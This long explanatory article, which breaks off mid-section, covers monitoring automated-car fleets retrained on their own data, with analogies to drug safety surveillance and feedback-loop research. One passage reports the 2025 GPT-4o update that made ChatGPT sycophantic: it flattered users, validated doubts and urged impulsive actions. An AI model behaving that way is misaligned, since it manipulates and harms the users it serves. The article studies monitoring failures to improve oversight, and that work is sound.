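# Monitoring deployed systems that are retrained on data from their own fleet

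## How fleets are retrained and what monitoring has to do

Post-deployment monitoring means finding out what harm a product does once people are using it. Most machines stay roughly as they left the factory, but developers of automated cars keep rebuilding the software that drives them. A developer records data from its cars on the road (fleet data), trains new models on a selection of it, sends the result to the same cars as an update, and repeats the process. A car may therefore look the same in autumn as it did in spring but drive differently, and anyone judging whether the cars have become more dangerous has to account for that.

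Since the 1960s, medicine regulators have had the comparable job of finding rare harms from products that have already passed their tests. Much of their method also applies to cars. Where it does not, the reason is usually how developers retrain a fleet.

### Who is driving

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016, which defines six levels. At Level 0 the car only warns the driver or helps briefly, as automatic emergency braking does. A Level 1 feature steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 feature does both at once. At all of these levels the human is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, according to the summary chart in SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022). From Level 3 up, the system does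 the whole driving task within its limits and is called an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 system, such as one that drives in traffic jams, may prompt the human to take over, but a Level 4 system, such as a local driverless taxi, will not. A Level 5 system would work like a Level 4 system, but everywhere and in all conditions.

The levels describe who is responsible, and a higher number does not mean better driving. This division of responsibility matters for monitoring because when a Level 2 car avoids a crash, the software may have driven well or the human may have stepped in. The crash record therefore measures the software and the human together.

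Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs a Level 4 service that adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The fleet had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Tesla's main product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is a Level 2 system in cars that customers have bought. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety evidence in support of European approval, reports about 1.9 billion miles driven with it in North America in 2025, counting only cars with the newer onboard computer.

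### One turn of the cycle at Waymo

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes how Waymo divides the work among three pieces of software. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator generates artificial traffic for practice and testing, and the Critic examines real and simulated driving to identify what was poor. All three are derived from one large model. The full-size "teacher" models are too big to run in a car, so engineers train smaller "student" models, which the cars run instead, to reproduce what the teachers do. They call this step distillation.

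Suppose a Waymo car passes too close to a double-parked van. The Critic goes through the fleet's logs from that week and flags the pass. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* explains that complaints from riders and residents can also reveal such an event. Automatic labelling software then sorts the relevant data into categories. Waymo next generates a better manoeuvre for the same moment, perhaps a wider berth at lower speed, and uses it as a training example. Engineers retrain the Driver and run the new candidate in the Simulator, where the Critic checks whether the fault has gone. If the candidate also passes the company's safety review, Waymo releases it to the fleet.

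Waymo calls this its outer loop, which runs through real streets. The inner loop stays inside the Simulator, where the Driver practises by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the software receives rewards for good actions and penalties for bad ones. For this to work, the simulation has to be "closed-loop", meaning that the surrounding traffic reacts to what the Driver does. In a plain replay of a recording, if the Driver braked earlier than the original car had, the vehicle behind would carry on as though nothing had changed.

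Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of skilled human drivers. It now writes that its fully autonomous mileage "far exceeds manual data". The Driver is clearly learning more and more from driving done by its earlier versions, although mileage doesn't measure their share of the training set.

For monitoring, the weak point of the outer loop is how it selects training examples. A fault that the Critic does not recognise produces no flag, and it produces no training example unless someone complains or there is a crash. The Driver and the Critic come from the same underlying model, so a blind spot in that model could plausibly affect both, even though Waymo presents the Critic as the safeguard against a Driver "grading its own homework". This is partly why evidence from outside the loop, such as a complaint or a police report, is valuable.

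The decision to release rests on judgement as well as measurement. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) sets out twelve criteria, which are partly meant to ensure that monitoring is in place to catch new risks. Waymo's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* describes the aim as assessing residual risk, the risk that remains after all the testing. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study, found a similar approach across several companies, which combine requirements, benchmarks and engineering judgement and have no universal threshold for release. According to Future Transport-News' *Waymo details criteria for safe deployment of autonomous vehicles*, Waymo goes through its readiness process before entering new areas, adopting new vehicle platforms or making major software upgrades. This leaves open how much checking a minor upgrade gets, which matters because a small change can also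 cause a regression, meaning that the new version does something worse than the old one.

An approval of this kind is a forecast that the company can compare with what happens. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already described monitoring as a way to check whether the cars meet the metrics on which the approval depended.

### Tesla's supervised fleet

Tesla's cycle is similar, but its data come from customers driving by hand. Tesla describes a neural network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". In 2025, customers manually drove about 25 billion miles in North America in Teslas with active safety features, roughly thirteen times the supervised mileage.

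Almost all of this is uneventful, so the problem is to find the few seconds worth keeping. In the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), listed several ways to find them. Engineers can write explicit triggers for certain events, or run small neural networks that look for particular kinds of scene. They can also compare what the driving model predicted with what then happened, and keep the cases where the two differ. The examples in the talk came from people who encountered something strange during everyday manual driving.

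Elluswamy described a simulator for testing, a neural network that generates the view from all eight cameras in response to the car's actions. Engineers can put the newest model in a situation where the car failed a year earlier, in one case by coming rather close to a pedestrian, and see whether it does better. They can also alter a recording so that another vehicle cuts across the car's path. Tesla's *AI & Robotics* describes large suites of test cases that include clips from the fleet and are meant partly to prevent regressions. Such a suite protects well against the return of old faults but less well against faults that no one has seen yet.

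Private ownership of cars limits the data a manufacturer receives from them. Under Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, the company receives camera clips for fleet learning only from owners who agree to share them. These clips last at most 30 seconds and are not linked to the owner or the car. After a collision or an airbag deployment, the car automatically sends a short clip that Tesla does link to the vehicle. The data may not capture an entire event, according to Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*. Waymo operates its own cars, so it does not need consent from private owners. Tesla has also begun to run robotaxis, which send the same two kinds of recording, according to its *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*.

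### Versions and exposure

Both companies train their models in data centres, and their cars don't normally learn while driving. Each car runs a version, which is a fixed release of the software and its trained models, until the next update. The product therefore changes in steps, which makes monitoring much easier because analysts can match every mile and every crash to a version and compare each version with the next.

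The steps are untidy in practice. Tessie's *2026.38.5.10 release notes & statistics*, a third-party copy of Tesla's notes, shows a release of 20 October 2026 that included "v14.3 Lite", a model for cars with the older onboard computer. Tesla had distilled it from the model in its newer cars, so two models with related names but different abilities were on the road at once. Some things also vary within a version. The same release lets the driver choose a speed profile, and more assertive profiles allow higher top speeds. Waymo updates its maps continuously. A careful record therefore also has to include the model variant, the driver's settings and the map updates.

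To turn a count of incidents into a rate, an analyst needs the exposure, meaning the amount of use in which harm could have occurred. Exposure is usually measured in miles for cars and may be measured in doses or patients for medicines. Ten crashes in one million miles is fifty times the rate of ten crashes in fifty million miles.

The overall crash rate also depends on the mix of roads. In Tesla's figures, highways made up 68.3% of supervised miles in 2024 and 63.1% in 2025, a shift the company attributes to the release of version 13 at the end of 2024. Suppose, for illustration, that in both years the system has one minor crash per million miles on highways and four per million elsewhere. The overall rate then rises about 8%, from 1.95 to 2.11 per million miles, although the software drives exactly as well as before on each type of road. An analyst who looked only at the overall rate would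 wrongly conclude that the software had got worse.

### Why regulators watch medicines after approval

Trials typically test a new medicine on some hundreds or a few thousand patients before it reaches the market. That is enough to show whether the medicine works and to find its common side effects, but far too few to find rare ones. If a harm affects each patient independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing at least one case among *n* patients is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 has only a 26% chance of producing any cases, and a single case would hardly prove that the medicine was the cause. The same formula leads to the "rule of three": if *n* patients show no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A trial of 3,000 with no cases therefore does not rule out a harm that affects one patient in 1,000.

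Trials also tend to leave out the people most likely to be harmed, such as pregnant women, the very frail, and patients on several other drugs, and they may end before a slow harm appears. The thalidomide disaster showed how serious the missed harms can be. Doctors prescribed the drug as a sedative in the late 1950s, and thousands of children were born with severe limb defects before manufacturers withdrew it. Governments responded by setting up permanent systems for reporting suspected harms.

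Pharmacovigilance, which grew out of those systems, is the detection and assessment of harms from medicines after they are on the market. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send in reports of suspected reactions. Analysts search the reports for patterns, hoping to find a signal, which is evidence of a possible new harm strong enough to investigate but not yet proof. Investigators then look for other explanations and for better data. If the harm seems real, the regulator can require a warning, restrict who may take the medicine, or remove it from sale.

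If a new version of a car's driving software causes a certain type of serious crash once in 100 million miles on average, a fleet that drives 50 million miles in a quarter has about a 39% chance of recording even one. If the developer replaces the version halfway through the quarter, the chance for that version falls to about 22%. Developers could not measure such a low crash rate with test drives before release, and they may not have enough fleet data to measure it before the next update.

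### Where cars differ from medicines

Three difficulties distinguish this monitoring from the medical monitoring it is modelled on: the product keeps changing, its behaviour affects the data collected about it, and its developer holds most of the evidence.

A pill has the same composition this year as last, so reports about it can be pooled across years. Miles driven under an old version of driving software are some evidence about the new one, but how much depends on what the developer changed, which outsiders may not be able to find out. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla FSD V14.3.13 rolls out with unchanged release notes* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Tesla sent out a version with the same release notes as the one before. The outlet took this to mean bug fixes, which is reasonable but only a guess. Freezing the software for longer would make the statistics easier but delay repairs. *The DevSafeOps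 Dilemma* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature on this conflict. Automotive safety standards demand slow and rigorous engineering, but developers also use rapid updates to respond to hazards they have found.

The second difficulty, which has no close counterpart in a tablet, is that a system's behavior affects the data used to retrain it. A car that hesitates at busy junctions, or that its owner trusts only on the highway, meets and records a particular selection of situations. The developer trains the next version on those records, and that version then changes what the fleet encounters. Such feedback loops can create harms and can also reduce the data that would reveal a harm.

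A doctor can notice and report a drug reaction without the manufacturer's involvement, but an automated car's sensor logs, software history and mileage are all held by the company. US regulators learn of many crashes only because a federal instruction, the Standing General Order, requires companies to report them. Companies often publish mileage in whatever form they prefer. When Tesla announced in December 2026 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the total included miles under human supervision. Even Tesla acknowledges that it cannot currently break down its fleet-wide data directly by weather, traffic density or time of day. A regulator who has the crash reports but not the miles driven on each software version cannot tell whether the newest release is worse than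 the last.

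## How retraining on fleet data can create harms and hide them

The feedback loop between a fleet and its training data works through several mechanisms. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of research on such loops, notes that their effects may become visible only some time after deployment.

### What the evaluator misses

Suppose a car's software passes cyclists too closely and edges into pedestrian crossings while someone is stepping off the kerb. The developer's evaluation software flags most of the close passes but few of the incidents at crossings, and only flagged events become training data. Engineers soon train away the close passes, but the training set contains few examples of the car edging into crossings.

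Suppose each fault initially causes 100 events a week and mileage stays constant. The evaluator catches 90% of the close passes (hazard A) and 10% of the crossing incidents (hazard B), and each retraining cycle removes half of the events the evaluator catches. Hazard A therefore shrinks by 45% per cycle and hazard B by 5%. The table gives weekly events, rounded.

| Cycles completed | Hazard A | Hazard B | All true events | Flagged events | Share flagged |
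|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 55 | 95 | 150 | 59 | 39% |
| 2 | 30 | 90 | 121 | 36 | 30% |
| 3 | 17 | 86 | 102 | 24 | 23% |
| 4 | 9 | 81 | 91 | 16 | 18% |

After four cycles, true events have fallen by 55%, but flagged events have fallen by 84%. The cars are safer, though much less so than the drop in flagged events suggests, and about nine in ten of the remaining events come from the hazard that the evaluator mostly misses. The evaluator is as good as before, but it catches a smaller share of events because retraining has removed the ones it was good at catching.

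Owners also narrow the data when they use a system only where they trust it. The survey calls this kind of narrowing a sampling feedback loop, and in extreme cases a group disappears from the training data.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses a related loop mathematically, in which a model generates data, a verifier filters them, and the model trains on what passes. In the simple case of linear regression, repeated retraining gradually replaces what the model learned from the original data with the assumptions built into the verifier. The model converges on the truth if the verifier is unbiased. With a slightly biased verifier, it may improve at first, because filtering removes noise, and then level off or get worse as the bias accumulates. Early gains are therefore poor evidence of how the model will eventually perform. A car fleet has the advantage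 of a continuing supply of real events from the street, but the evaluator still filters those events before they are used for training.

### Waymo's Driver and its Critic

A separate Critic does help to keep the Driver from "grading its own homework". It analyses logs once the consequences of a manoeuvre are known, and Waymo tunes it to detect many kinds of poor driving, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking.

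The Driver, the Critic and the Simulator share a foundation model, so a weakness in that model could affect all three. If it represents a child on a low scooter poorly, the Driver may misjudge the child, the Critic may rate the Driver's pass as normal, and the Simulator may seldom generate such a child for practice. The Critic also verifies the fixes for the faults it has flagged, so the same weakness could affect both finding a fault and checking its fix. How serious this is depends on how often the Driver and the Critic fail on the same events, which neither of Waymo's two accounts of the system reports.

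Waymo has safeguards that depend less on the Critic. In the car, a separate validation layer checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a path risks a collision. The layer may not be fully independent, because it uses AI and Waymo says the foundation model produces signals for validating paths. If the model failed to perceive an object, both the Driver and the validation layer could perhaps miss it.

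Human judgement before a release and complaints from riders and residents are further checks. In the example above, if residents reported 5% of each hazard, complaints would fall from ten a week to between four and five, matching the true decline of 55%, which the flags exaggerate. Real complaints are unlikely to cover both hazards so evenly, but a large gap between the trends in complaints and flags would be a reason to look at drives that the Critic had passed.

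### A fix that breaks something else

Retraining changes a model's behaviour in many situations at once, so fixing one problem can cause another. Engineers might retrain a car to brake earlier for pedestrians near the kerb, but the car might then also brake for people waiting at bus stops and be hit from behind. A test suite with hundreds of kerb scenes and little following traffic would show an improvement.

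One of the best-described regressions occurred in a chatbot, and the developer's own measurements helped to hide it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made a model more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, reward signals score the model's responses. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early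 assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The model generally did well on OpenAI's tests with fixed sets of prompts, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Such tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had just been added to training, so this one was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to win approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

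The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early use and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also admitted that it had expected the update to be subtle, had not announced it in advance, and had published release notes with too little information. People noticed the fault within days because so many users could see it. A driving fault that causes one crash in 100 million miles would be far harder to notice.

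### Harms that people prevent

When a human supervises the car, their interventions can keep the software's dangerous mistakes out of the crash record. Suppose one version of the software would cause ten crashes per million miles without intervention, and drivers prevent 90% of them, leaving one. The next version would cause twenty, but drivers have become warier and prevent 95%, again leaving one. The crash rate is unchanged although the software is twice as dangerous. Waymo argues that humans may "unconsciously smooth over" novel situations, and gives this as one reason for valuing driverless miles. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, but the example above supports it.

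Hospitals face the same problem with software that predicts which patients will deteriorate. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient successfully, the patient doesn't deteriorate, and the alert looks like a false alarm in the record. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this with a model whose true accuracy never changed. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the model's measured sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) was about 40% too low, and the measured share of alerts that were correct was about 65% too low. A hospital that trusted these figures might stop using a model that was saving lives.

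One remedy is to withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients, which is ethically difficult. The equivalent in a car, telling drivers not to intervene, would be indefensible. Ansari and colleagues instead use the known effect of the treatment to estimate what would have happened without the model. Their method recovered the true accuracy in simulations, but it assumes that no unmeasured factor influences both who gets treated and who deteriorates. A car developer could simulate the seconds after a takeover as though the driver had done nothing, but the result would depend on how realistically the simulated traffic behaved.

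People can also make a wrong prediction come true. If a car wrongly expects a van to cut in and brakes hard, the van's driver may see the gap and take it, and the log then contains an apparently correct prediction. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates the same problem in medicine, using data on about 31,000 intensive-care stays, roughly 10% of which ended in death. In the simulation, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies. The next round of training then treats the mistake as a correct answer.

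The researchers set the initial false-positive rate at 20% and updated the model repeatedly. When doctors trusted the model completely, the rate kept climbing. AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, remained stable because the order of the patients hardly changed, even as more of them crossed the threshold for a prediction of death. In another run with a different kind of model, a version trained on the first two years of data and never updated outperformed one that the researchers updated every year inside the feedback loop.

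Retraining on all the data, including the original set, rather than only the latest year's slowed the damage, as did scepticism among doctors. The best practical filter was to drop every new case that the model had flagged as positive. A car developer using the same filter might discard the events most worth learning from.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, showed that a model retrained on data its own predictions have influenced can deteriorate while the recorded outcomes suggest that it is stable or improving. A silent trial, in which the model makes predictions that doctors never see, cannot reveal this problem because those predictions don't influence the data. The same limit applies to a new driving model that runs in the background while another version controls the car.

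These simulations assume the worst case, in which every relevant error changes the outcome. In a simulation by Vaid and colleagues based on 130,000 critical-care admissions, a mortality model's specificity fell by 9 to 39% after retraining, so it raised more false alarms (HealthDay, 2023). *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) found a milder effect for CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration on the wards of a Toronto hospital since 2020. Its retraining simulations were informed by surveys and chart reviews for 100 consecutive alerts. Each retraining lowered AUC by less than 2%, but the losses accumulated.

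The risk of harm depends largely on how often a prediction changes what happens. A doctor can ignore an alert, but a driverless car acts on every prediction it makes, which puts it closer to the worst case. Accuracy is also an unreliable guide to harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes how models can cause harm after deployment while their measured performance holds up, and how a decline in performance can be a sign of benefit.

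### When the surroundings respond

Other road users may adapt to the cars. Hypothetically, pedestrians might learn that a robotaxi always yields and begin to step out in front of it. The next version, trained on those encounters, would drive more cautiously near the kerb, which would encourage more people to step out. Tests on last year's recordings would miss the change because they show how pedestrians behaved before it.

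Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a general theory of models that influence what they predict. A model with parameters θ produces, once in use, a distribution of data D(θ). Retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest expected loss, or prediction error, on the data that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θₜ).

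The loop has reached a stable point when retraining gives back the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to such a point when ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the loss's gradient can change. They also used real credit data to simulate a lender whose applicants altered details, such as their number of credit lines, to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when these details were hard to alter, but diverged when they were easy to alter.

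A loop can be stable and still produce a bad result. The pedestrian loop might settle into a state where cars crawl past every bus stop and people step out without looking. Further retraining would not change this, but pedestrians would be in danger whenever a human-driven car came along.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that a loop can converge even under strong feedback. Let f* be the stable signal, the part of the outcome that the model does not influence, and let *a* be its strength. Let *b* be the strength of the feedback and *d* a penalty on large predictions, a form of regularisation. In the simplest version, each retraining gives

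fₜ₊₁ = (a f* + b fₜ) / (1 + d).

This converges when the size of *b* is less than 1 + *d*. With *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and no penalty, the predictions diverge. With *d* = 4, the distance from the resting point shrinks to 40% of its previous value each round, and the predictions settle at one third of f*. A model like this would rank scenes correctly by danger but get the size of the danger wrong. Hardt shows how to estimate the feedback from two successive retrainings and correct the scale, provided that the signal and the feedback stay constant, which they may not do in traffic.

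*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a retraining procedure that needs no assumption about how the data respond to the deployed model. After each retraining, the procedure chooses at random among all the versions produced so far. A car company that used it would keep reinstalling old versions in its cars, including ones with known faults.

### What keeps a loop stable

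Data from outside the loop also help limit the amplification of bias. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) added 5,000 examples to a training set before each round of retraining, with the latest model labelling either 80% or 50% of them. They proved that if training adds at most δ of bias relative to its data, total amplification stays below δ(m + k)/m, where *m* is the number of new human-labelled examples per round and *k* is the number labelled by the model. This limit is 5δ when the model labels 80% of the new examples and 2δ when it labels half. The result also assumes that δ does not grow as the dataset does.

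In a set of images in which half showed dogs, the excess of "dog" predictions grew by only 0.8 percentage points with 80% model labelling and 0.3 with 50%. Overall accuracy improved over the same 90 rounds, even though this error grew. A second experiment began with a much larger bias. It used images of activities for which about 70% of the original labels were female, but the first model predicted female 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that figure had risen to 97% with 80% model labelling and 95% with 50%.

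How a model labels ambiguous objects affects what the next model learns. If two thirds of the ambiguous shapes beside a road are bags and one third are animals, a labeller that always picks the likelier answer will call them all bags, and the next model will learn that such shapes are never animals. A labeller that answers "bag" two thirds of the time and "animal" one third of the time preserves the proportions, although it still mislabels individual objects. Taori and Hashimoto found a similar effect in GPT-2, an early language model. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks in its text, a sign of repetition, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the likeliest wording, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it sampled.

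*Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) tested the effect of the feedback loop separately from the effect of machine-generated text. The study used language models that updated their own weights while generating long texts, whereas cars do not normally update theirs on the road. Learning from their own output made all three models worse at predicting human writing. When a frozen copy of the model generated the training text instead, over 98% of the damage disappeared in the two smaller models, the only ones tested this way. Most of the damage in those two models therefore came from the model influencing what it would learn from next, rather than from the use of machine-generated text.

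The timing of the human text also mattered. Replacing 33 of 105 generated passages with human text left about 6% of the harm when the replacements were evenly spaced and about 60% when they came in bursts. This suggests that a steady supply of independently labelled drives may be more useful to a fleet than an occasional large audit, though the percentages can't be assumed to hold for cars.

Luo and colleagues also tried checking each update against independent human text before keeping it. This removed almost all the damage in the two smaller models while preserving their ability to learn from real text. A car developer could similarly test each candidate on drives that a separate process selected and labelled, and keep those drives out of training so that the test remains independent for the next candidate.

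## Recording which version drove how many miles

After a new version passes its tests and is released to the fleet, the developer needs to compare its driving with that of the version it replaced. Crash totals for the whole brand cannot show the difference because they combine crashes from both versions. Jang's *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of how to insure driverless cars, treats each software release as a sudden change in risk. Insurers of human drivers can assume that risk changes slowly because the population of drivers changes slowly.

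People have long confused the total miles driven by a company's cars with the miles driven by a single software version. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) pointed out that Google's cars had driven 1.9 million miles, but Google and Tesla had both kept updating their software during testing and use. The newest version had therefore driven fewer miles than the companies claimed.

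### What pooling hides

Suppose a fleet has 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, and a new version doubles that to 1.6. If the new version drives 10% of the miles, the pooled rate is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.88.

Suppose a new version has twice the old version's rate of injury crashes and drives 5 million of the fleet's 50 million miles in a quarter. The developer would expect 44 injury crashes across the fleet instead of 40, a rise of 10%. At the old rate, chance alone would produce 44 or more in over 25% of such quarters, so the total would not alarm anyone. Splitting the data by version would show about eight crashes in the new version's 5 million miles, where the old version would have had about four. Chance would produce eight or more only about 5% of the time, which is a reason to look closer, although confirming the rise would take more miles.

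Pooling different types of crash also makes an increase in one type harder to see. If a type that makes up 5% of all crashes triples, the total rises by only 10%. If it triples only in a version that drives 10% of the miles, the total rises by 1%.

### What to log

The basic record shows how many miles each car drove on each version, split by place, road type and driving mode, along with the car's hardware and the date it installed each update. Crash reports need the same fields, with the same definitions, so that an analyst can divide the crashes by the corresponding miles. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes the RAVE checklist for studies of past crashes, which similarly requires that crash and exposure data match and that the comparison account for geography, road type and operating conditions.

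The installation date matters because cars don't all update at once. Suppose the fleet drives 10 million miles in the two weeks after a release, but only 3 million of them on the new version. If the new version's rate is 1.6 injury crashes per million miles, twice the old version's 0.8, it will have 4.8 crashes on average. An analyst who divided those crashes by all 10 million miles would get a rate of 0.48 and wrongly conclude that the new version had cut the injury crash rate by 40%.

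Where a version drives can matter just as much. Jang matched 648 reported Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026 with an estimated 116 million miles. The rate was 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix, about 7 in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and 10.2 in Austin. A version that reached Austin first would look worse than one that started in Phoenix, even if both drove equally well. The true gap between Austin and the other cities is probably smaller, because Waymo's published mileage did not match the study period. Jang instead divided the miles among the cities by their shares of the all-time total, which probably gives too few recent miles to a newer market such as Austin.

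The same crash reports show why version labels need to be precise. Over eleven months they contain only three labels: fifth-generation hardware with software version 9, the same hardware with version 10, and sixth-generation hardware with version 10. Because the labels include the hardware, an analyst with the mileage for each label could compare two generations of car on the same numbered software. But Waymo probably released more than three updates in that time, so each label may cover several versions that drove differently.

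Tesla's safety reports illustrate the difficulty of accounting for driving mode. From 2018 Tesla published the average distance between crashes in three categories: with its Level 2 system Autopilot on, with only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, and with neither. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) examines Tesla's January 2023 revision of its past figures. Tesla merged the categories into Autopilot on and Autopilot off, and removed crashes that it had counted twice or that fell below its severity threshold. The revisions heavily affected the figures for driving without active safety features, which was surprising because earlier research had found that drivers mostly leave those features on. Tesla's reports were the only national source of crash rates for Level 2 systems, so outsiders had nothing to check them against.

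A crash report alone cannot fill these gaps. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) used US crash data with 137 fields, including software version and "mileage". The mileage field covers only the car that crashed, not the distance the rest of the fleet drove on the same version.

### The cost of starting again

The strictest way to use these records is to restart the mile count at every release, but a lower count gives a looser bound on crash rates. By the rule of three, after *n* miles without a given kind of crash, the upper 95% bound on its rate is about 3/*n* per mile, because at any higher rate the chance of driving *n* miles without one would be below 5%.

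US drivers have a fatal crash roughly once every 100 million miles. To show that a version does better, a developer needs about 300 million miles on that version without a fatal crash. A fleet driving 50 million miles a quarter would take eighteen months to cover that distance. The table shows the best bound on the fatal crash rate that each version can reach before it is replaced, if the whole fleet runs it and no fatal crash occurs.

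| Time between releases | Miles per version | Upper bound, fatal crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 200 million | 1.5 |
| Three months | 50 million | 6 |
| One month | 17 million | 18 |
| Two weeks | 8 million | 39 |

A developer with monthly releases can pool the year's twelve versions to get a valid bound of 1.5 on their average, weighted by miles. The bound for the newest version, based only on its own miles, is still 18. Pooling gives the developer more information about the past year's driving, but it doesn't show that the cars now on the road are equally safe.

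### When versions can share evidence

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software that the claim covers. It says that statistical models of how software improves might allow some evidence from earlier versions to count, but that this is probably infeasible for machine-learning components because nobody can explain well enough how they work.

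Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for a middle way between keeping all the old evidence and discarding it. Their method is Bayesian, so it updates a prior belief with data. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method reports the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with them would give.

In their example, a car that has driven through the winter is about to drive through the summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, and 80% confident that the chance of failure in each season is at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios. The assessor wants to show that the chance of failure in summer is below 1 in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence in that claim is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this lower bound to 89.9%, about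 as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving raises it by less and less.

In the example, the season changes but the software stays fixed, and the researchers leave software updates for future work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises related work on vehicles that do change, but that work also relies on assumptions of improvement. Such an assumption is awkward for a retrained model, because monitoring is meant to test whether the new version is at least as good as the old one. Independent evidence that new model weights are safer is also harder to find than evidence that summer driving is easier, which weather records can supply.

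Insurers use another compromise, called partial pooling. In its classical form, the estimate for a group is

*Z* × (the group's own rate) + (1 − *Z*) × (the overall rate),

where *Z* grows from 0 towards 1 as the group accumulates miles. In Jang's data Austin had a *Z* of only 0.115, so its rate of 10.2 shrank to an estimate of 6.1. The study's full model applies the same idea to versions, and allows a version to do better in one city than another.

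This is sensible for setting a premium, because small groups produce erratic rates, but it works poorly as a warning of danger. With a *Z* of 0.12, the dangerous version's rate of 1.6 in the first example shrinks to about 0.97, not far above the pooled 0.88. The shrinkage is greatest just after release, when a warning would be most useful. Developers should therefore watch each version's own count and keep pooled estimates for questions about the whole fleet. Full pooling is reasonable when a change, such as a new menu on the passenger screen, could not affect the outcome. Either way, the record should keep the versions apart, because an analyst can merge them later but cannot split a combined total.

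### A medicine that changed: Eprex

Some medicines also change while they are on sale. Manufacturers of biologics, which are medicines made by or from living organisms, frequently alter the production process. Francescon, Fornasier and Baldo (2018), in *EU pharmacovigilance regulatory requirements of anticancer biosimilar monoclonal antibodies*, quote a saying in the field that "the process makes the product". The European Medicines Agency requires companies to test the product from before and after a change to show that it is still as safe and effective.

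Eprex is a brand of epoetin alfa, a manufactured form of the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. Doctors give it to patients with anaemia, including many with kidney disease. In 1998 the maker replaced its stabiliser, albumin from human blood, with a detergent called polysorbate 80 in most countries outside the United States. According to Northwestern University's *System Helps Curb Severe Anemia* (2004), the reason was a fear that albumin could transmit a variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease.

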